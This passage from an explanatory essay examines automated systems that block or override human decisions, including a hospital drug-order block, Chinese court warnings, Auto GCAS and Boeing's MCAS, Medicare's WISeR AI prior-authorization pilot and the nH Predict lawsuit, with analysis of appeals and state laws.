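The trial's definition of success helps explain why the board and the researchers were surprised. A doctor who dropped an order counted as a success whether the order was dangerous or the patient needed it. The figure of 57.2% therefore measures how often doctors gave way, and only some unknown share of those decisions were improvements. Strom said that about 300 patients a year at the hospitals received both drugs, and that this was sometimes justified, for instance in people with HIV.

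If clinicians in the intervention group had dropped orders at the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194 instead of 111. By this rough estimate, the board had to weigh about 85 extra dropped orders against four known delays, all caused by the block, or one delay for every 21 extra dropped orders. If two of the 85 combinations would have caused a serious bleed, the block did more good than harm as long as a bleed was more than twice as bad as a delay. If none would have, the block caused delays without preventing any serious bleeds. We can't tell from the trial's main result how many bleeds the block prevented, because it only counts orders.

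There is also no sign that clinicians learned to avoid the combination. Those who faced the block placed 4,203 orders for the two drugs and triggered 194 alerts, or 4.6%. The control group placed 4,623 orders and triggered 148, or 3.2%. The two groups' patients may have differed, but if the block had taught doctors to plan around the interaction, the blocked group would probably have had the lower rate. Tennis officials changed their first calls because they expected to be challenged, whereas these doctors seem to have changed course only after the computer stopped them. This may be because most of them rarely met the block, as nearly 2,000 clinicians shared the 342 alerts across both groups.

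More recent research has mostly been about alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that 58 of them reported better prescribing. Improvements were less common in the randomised trials (eight of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56). Most of the studies did not meet the reviewers' quality standards.

Only about one study in six measured patient outcomes. Seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays, and one found a rise in infections after surgery, although its researchers thought the rate was still acceptable. Strom's trial was among the eight randomised trials that reported better prescribing, and it would look like a straightforward success if judged on that result alone.

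The review doesn't separate hard stops from alerts that a doctor can dismiss, so its results can't show whether blocks in general do more harm than good. Strom told HCPLive, in *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously". His example of a proper use is stopping a doctor from prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The doctor in that case is very unlikely to know something that would make the order right, and a delay in treating acne does little harm. When the order is an antibiotic for a serious infection, the doctor may have a good reason for it, and a delay can do much more harm.

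### Warnings to Chinese judges

Courts have not yet tested anything as forceful as these systems, but some Chinese courts come closer than most by warning judges when a draft ruling is unusual. In some of these courts, the warning reportedly also goes to the judge's superiors.

China's Supreme People's Court said in a December 2022 opinion that AI must not make rulings in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output is for reference only, judges remain responsible for their decisions, and people in the courts may decline AI help or stop using it. By that standard, a deviation warning is advice, or at most a requirement that the judge reconsider.

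An AI warning that a superior can see can put more pressure on a judge than private advice does. If she ignores it, she may have to explain herself, and if a higher court later changes her ruling, there will be a record that she was warned. McLaughlin and Spiess describe this kind of extra personal loss, which could lead a judge to give an ordinary sentence in a case she thinks is unusual. The right to decline the AI's help does little to protect her from this pressure if the warning goes to someone else.

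Little is known about how often this happens. Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and their co-authors, who study Chinese law, wrote in 2021 that courts in China were using automated analysis to monitor judges and make their decisions more uniform. They warned that the data were incomplete, that the algorithms were often untested and that judges could lose authority. They described the systems and their risks but did not measure how judges responded.

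If sentences become more uniform after a court introduces software that checks draft rulings and warns judges about departures, the judges may have stopped making careless departures, or they may have stopped making justified ones. The court could learn more by saving each draft before the software checks it, then asking senior judges to compare a sample of the drafts with the final rulings without telling them which is which. To find out whether judges had also started writing more cautious drafts, the court would have to introduce the warnings to randomly chosen judges first and the rest later.

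## Speed, reversibility and appeal

The Pennsylvania hospitals dropped their computer's block on two drugs after it delayed urgent treatment for four patients whose doctors were ready to act. In other emergencies, people are too slow, and a machine that had to wait for their approval would be useless.

### Pulling a fighter out of a dive

Military pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious after a tight turn. Such crashes cause 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works in four steps:

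1. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.
2. It calculates whether an emergency climb would still clear the ground.
3. If the pilot has done nothing by almost the last moment at which that climb would work, it rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up hard.
4. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, it gives control back.

The pilot can override Auto GCAS from the control stick. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one of these pilots was a trainee who had passed out. A warning could not have saved him, because he could not have responded.

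The system made 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure in tests that ended in 2010, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. That is fairly strong evidence against a failure rate above about 0.2%, by the calculation used earlier for Utah's prescription reviews. A machine that takes control also has to avoid doing so needlessly. The system's engineers ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way.

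Waiting until the last moment serves those first two aims. Suppose 1,000 pilots dive towards a ridge, and 999 of them intend to pull up in time. A system that took control ten seconds early would interrupt all 1,000 when only one needed help. If it waits, the 999 pull up themselves, and it takes control only from the pilot who cannot. By then, the pilot's failure to act is strong evidence that something is wrong.

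### Boeing's MCAS

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to its 737 MAX airliner, whose larger engines tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. The original version worked like this:

1. MCAS read one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, the wings lose lift.
2. If the sensor showed a steep angle while the pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds.
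3. The pilot could stop this and raise the nose again with switches on the control column.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released those switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again if the sensor still showed a steep angle.
5. To stop the cycle for good, the pilot had to cut the power to the tail's motor and then adjust the tail by turning a wheel.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed over to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight cut the power to the motor that MCAS controlled, but they were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently switched the power back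 on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Investigators of the first crash also criticised the aircraft's maintenance and the crew's response, so the design was not the only cause. Another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before, cut the power and landed safely, but the passengers' lives should not have depended on which pilots were on duty.

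| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | a crash is imminent | one sensor shows a steep angle |
| How it ends | returns control once the aircraft is clear | can start again after five seconds |
| Result of a false alarm | a needless climb | a push towards the ground |
| How the pilot overrides it | from the control stick | by cutting the power and turning a wheel |

The most important difference between Auto GCAS and MCAS is the effect of a false alarm. A false alarm from Auto GCAS usually leaves the pilot annoyed but higher up, with time to recover, whereas one from MCAS used up the height and time the pilots needed to work out what was happening. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show a steep angle, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up.

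Auto GCAS and MCAS follow fixed rules that engineers wrote and do not learn, so their records are evidence about how to hand control to a machine and back, but not about how well AI judges an emergency.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

An insurer has days to decide whether to pay for a back injection, so the need for speed can't justify leaving people out of the decision. But the patient may be in pain while waiting. Refusing to pay doesn't forbid the treatment, but it has much the same effect as blocking the doctor's order if the patient can't afford it.

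Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. In January 2026 it began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need approval before treatment, known as prior authorization, to be sure that Medicare will pay for 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or misuse. Private companies use AI to help review the requests.

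The pilot was meant to solve a real problem. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13 services, had risen by nearly 700% in two years. But the official in charge of the pilot acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit fraud, waste or abuse.

BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (2026) describes the case of Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition. Medicare refused three times to cover an injection that his doctors had ordered as part of a procedure. After the third denial, he learned that AI was involved.

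The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, describes the process differently. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, technology alone cannot deny a request, and a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. Companies should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. Jeremy Friese, whose company Humata Health handles requests in Oklahoma, told BBC Science Focus that its AI "can only be used to say yes", which is the one-way rule for insurance described earlier.

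Both accounts could be true. A clinician may have signed Magnuson's denials after AI had done most of the work, and nobody outside the company can tell how carefully that person read his file. Some doctors doubt that anyone reads the files properly. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that a denial gave a patient's numbness as the reason, although he had recorded four times that the patient had none. He and others suspect that AI invents or garbles facts. Friese said he had not heard of any such errors, and a hurried human reviewer could have made the same mistake.

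In Texas, where Cohere Health reviews the requests, about 62% are approved on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So more than half of the requests that were not approved at first were approved later. The physicians are evidently doing more than signing off on the first result, but those patients had to wait for an approval that a better first check might have given them immediately.

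### Delays and incentives

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of the pilot's records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, received after suing for them. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so a high denial rate doesn't prove that the denials were wrong.

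Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and the Arizona company had sent no letters. Hospitals in Washington said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. The letters show that CMS noticed the problems and demanded fixes, but, as Hanson points out, they don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

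Ohio's company, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would approve every request until its software worked, according to EFF. This was a safer course because Medicare might pay for some useless treatment, but nobody would go without care due to unfinished software.

The companies' pay is also a worry, because they receive a share of the savings from requests they deny. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says a company earns nothing from a denial if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal, and it must bear the cost of reviewing the request again. These safeguards are sensible, but if nobody challenges a wrong denial, the company keeps its payment. CMS also audits decisions and cuts the pay of companies with low quality scores, though EFF found that the cut is only 5% to 10%.

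Congress has not settled the pilot's future. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, and a House committee's attempt to cut off the pilot's funding stalled. The temporary spending law that has kept the pilot running expires on 11 December, Hanson reports, so lawmakers could try again then. Unless they stop it, the pilot will continue until the end of 2031.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

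The best-known lawsuit over algorithms and insurance concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

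A deceased patient's estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealthcare let an algorithm called nH Predict replace its doctors' judgement, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The algorithm allegedly compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care the patient will need. The plaintiffs say the company made its employees follow the estimate under threat of dismissal, whatever the treating doctor recommended. UnitedHealthcare denied using nH Predict.

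Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites reports of an internal target to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. The target may have applied to an average over many patients, which would leave more room for individual exceptions. But if staff risked their jobs by departing from the prediction, they could not treat it as only advice.

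No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The court expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's fall, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

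### What appeals reveal about errors

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. This is often misreported as a claim that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. Potter reports that the plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, out of 10,000 denials, about 20 were appealed and about 18 were reversed, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 were wrong.

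Better data exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole, although they cover every denial and not only those in which an algorithm played a part. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* gives the figures in the first row:

| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
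| nH Predict, as alleged | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% |

Because of the selective labels problem, the share of wrong denials in the first row could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%, even if every appeal reached the right answer. The true figure is probably well below the success rate of appeals, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Some people also win only because their doctor supplies a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. But some people with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal.

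KFF's newer analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, found that 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, 47% in private Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. It covers only 14 insurers, so the Medicare Advantage figure being lower than in the earlier analysis doesn't show that decisions have improved. An insurer could find out how often it was wrong by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

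### Reversible on paper

A patient with the right to appeal can still be stuck with a wrong denial. If people with wrong denials appealed and won as often as everyone else in the 2024 figures, nine in ten of those denials would stand, even if insurers decided every appeal instantly. Faster appeals would help those who use them, but getting more people to appeal, or reviewing denials automatically, would help far more.

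Appeals take time as well. Medicare Advantage has four levels of appeal, ending with a hearing before the Medicare Appeals Council. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case allege that UnitedHealthcare issued a new denial whenever a patient won, so patients had to keep appealing until they gave up. They also allege that it paid the few claims that reached the last stages, which kept those claims out of court. The judge accepted that finishing the appeals process would be futile if these allegations were true, and he let the patients sue without finishing it.

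He also had to consider whether waiting would cause harm "that cannot be remedied by later payment of the benefits requested", which is close to what a high remedy cost means here. A patient who goes without rehabilitation may never regain the strength to walk, even if a cheque arrives two years later. Dorota Gribbin, a doctor in New Jersey, told KFF Health News about a WISeR patient who had already gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time approval came. The delay alone had made the approval worthless, although Medicare had reversed nothing in the patient's case.

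WISeR makes formal appeals harder in another way. A doctor may resubmit a request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a reviewing clinician. But the right of appeal that CMS describes applies to denied claims for payment, which exist only after the patient has been treated. Patients who want to appeal must therefore risk having to pay the bill, which some cannot afford to do. Magnuson offered to pay for his injection himself, at a potential cost of $600, and after the procedure he was still waiting to hear whether he owed the money.

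There is a reasonable case for reviewing some treatments before they happen, because Medicare can try to recover a payment it should not have made, but nobody can undo a needless operation. WISeR covers some knee and spine surgery, and for a patient who would gain nothing from surgery, a delay is much easier to put right than an infection. This supports pausing to check an operation that can safely wait, but not leaving a request unanswered for 83 days or treating an injection for severe pain as though it could wait just as easily.

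### Laws against denial by AI alone

California passed the first prominent American law on this problem, SB 1120, in 2024. It says that an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the relevant field must make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The tool may not base its output only on data about a group, which is what the plaintiffs say nH Predict did. Several other states have followed:

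| State | Law | Took effect | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1120 | January 2025 | a qualified professional must decide on medical necessity |
| Texas | SB 815 | September 2025 | an automated system may not make a denial, even in part |
| Maryland | HB 820 | October 2025 | an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska | LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
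| Arizona | HB 2175 | July 2026 | a medical director must review each denial and use independent judgement |

Other states have no such rule. Florida, for instance, has no regulations that specifically address AI in insurance, according to International Business Times UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

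These laws also do little for people on Medicare. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage override most state laws, as the Minnesota judge explained when he dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealthcare, and states do not run traditional Medicare. Texas and Arizona therefore have strict rules for the insurers they regulate, while their older residents go through WISeR and depend on federal rules. CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024 that an algorithm may help predict how long a patient will need care, but that they may not end care based on that prediction alone.

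The European right to human intervention covers many kinds of automated decisions, whereas these American laws cover one industry. The American laws share the European right's main weakness, which is that a signature may satisfy them. According to a complaint that Potter describes, a system at the insurer Cigna let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Nebraska's rule might permit that if the doctor counted as a second basis for the decision. Arizona's demand for independent judgement is harder to satisfy, but to enforce it a regulator would need to know how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software.

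A law could also deal with delay by treating a request as approved if the insurer misses the deadline. Insurers would then have a strong reason to answer on time. But they would also pay for some treatment they could properly have refused, so a legislature might exclude operations that are risky or especially prone to fraud.

### One decision or thousands

*Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) observes that policy responses to automation often concentrate on its immediate effects on individuals. An appeal has the same focus, so it can correct one patient's denial while the software keeps making the same mistake in other cases.

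Suppose that a single fault, such as software confusing the neck with the middle of the back, caused 2% of the 20,000 denials in WISeR's first three months, affecting 400 patients. If they appealed at the Medicare Advantage rate, there would be 46 appeals, probably handled by different people who would each see only one odd mistake. At the rate alleged for nH Predict, there would most likely be one appeal or none. If someone noticed the pattern and had the software fixed, the fix would protect later patients but would not help the 400 unless the company also searched its records and reopened their cases.

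Once a company knows what went wrong with its software, it can often find every affected case in its records within hours. That would be very difficult if hundreds of clinicians had each made different mistakes. The records help only if the company searches them, so a rule could require it to look for similar cases whenever an appeal uncovers a fault in the software, and to reopen them without waiting for the patients to ask.

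Some faults never lead to an appeal, because the people affected don't know they have lost anything. The Markup (2020) describes a tool that chose patients for extra care based on how much their treatment had cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the tool underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting the bias would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving the extra care from 17.7 to 46.5. Patients the tool passed over received no denial letter, and their own files would not have shown them that anything was wrong. Researchers found the fault by comparing thousands of patients.

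A system may stay in use even after a conspicuous failure. After the Lion Air crash, American regulators treated MCAS failures as a problem each crew could correct in flight. They told pilots how to respond but let the 737 MAX keep flying. Their own analysis estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the design. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet only after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, less than five months later. American airlines could not fly passengers in the 737 MAX again until late 2020.

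An organisation that corrects a policy late may be unable to restore much of what people lost. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) in the nH Predict case explains that one way to measure damages is by how much customers overpaid for their insurance. The plaintiffs argue that everyone who bought a plan paid for decisions by doctors and got something worth less. If they win on that basis, even customers who never had a claim denied could receive money, but the money would not give patients the rehabilitation they went without.
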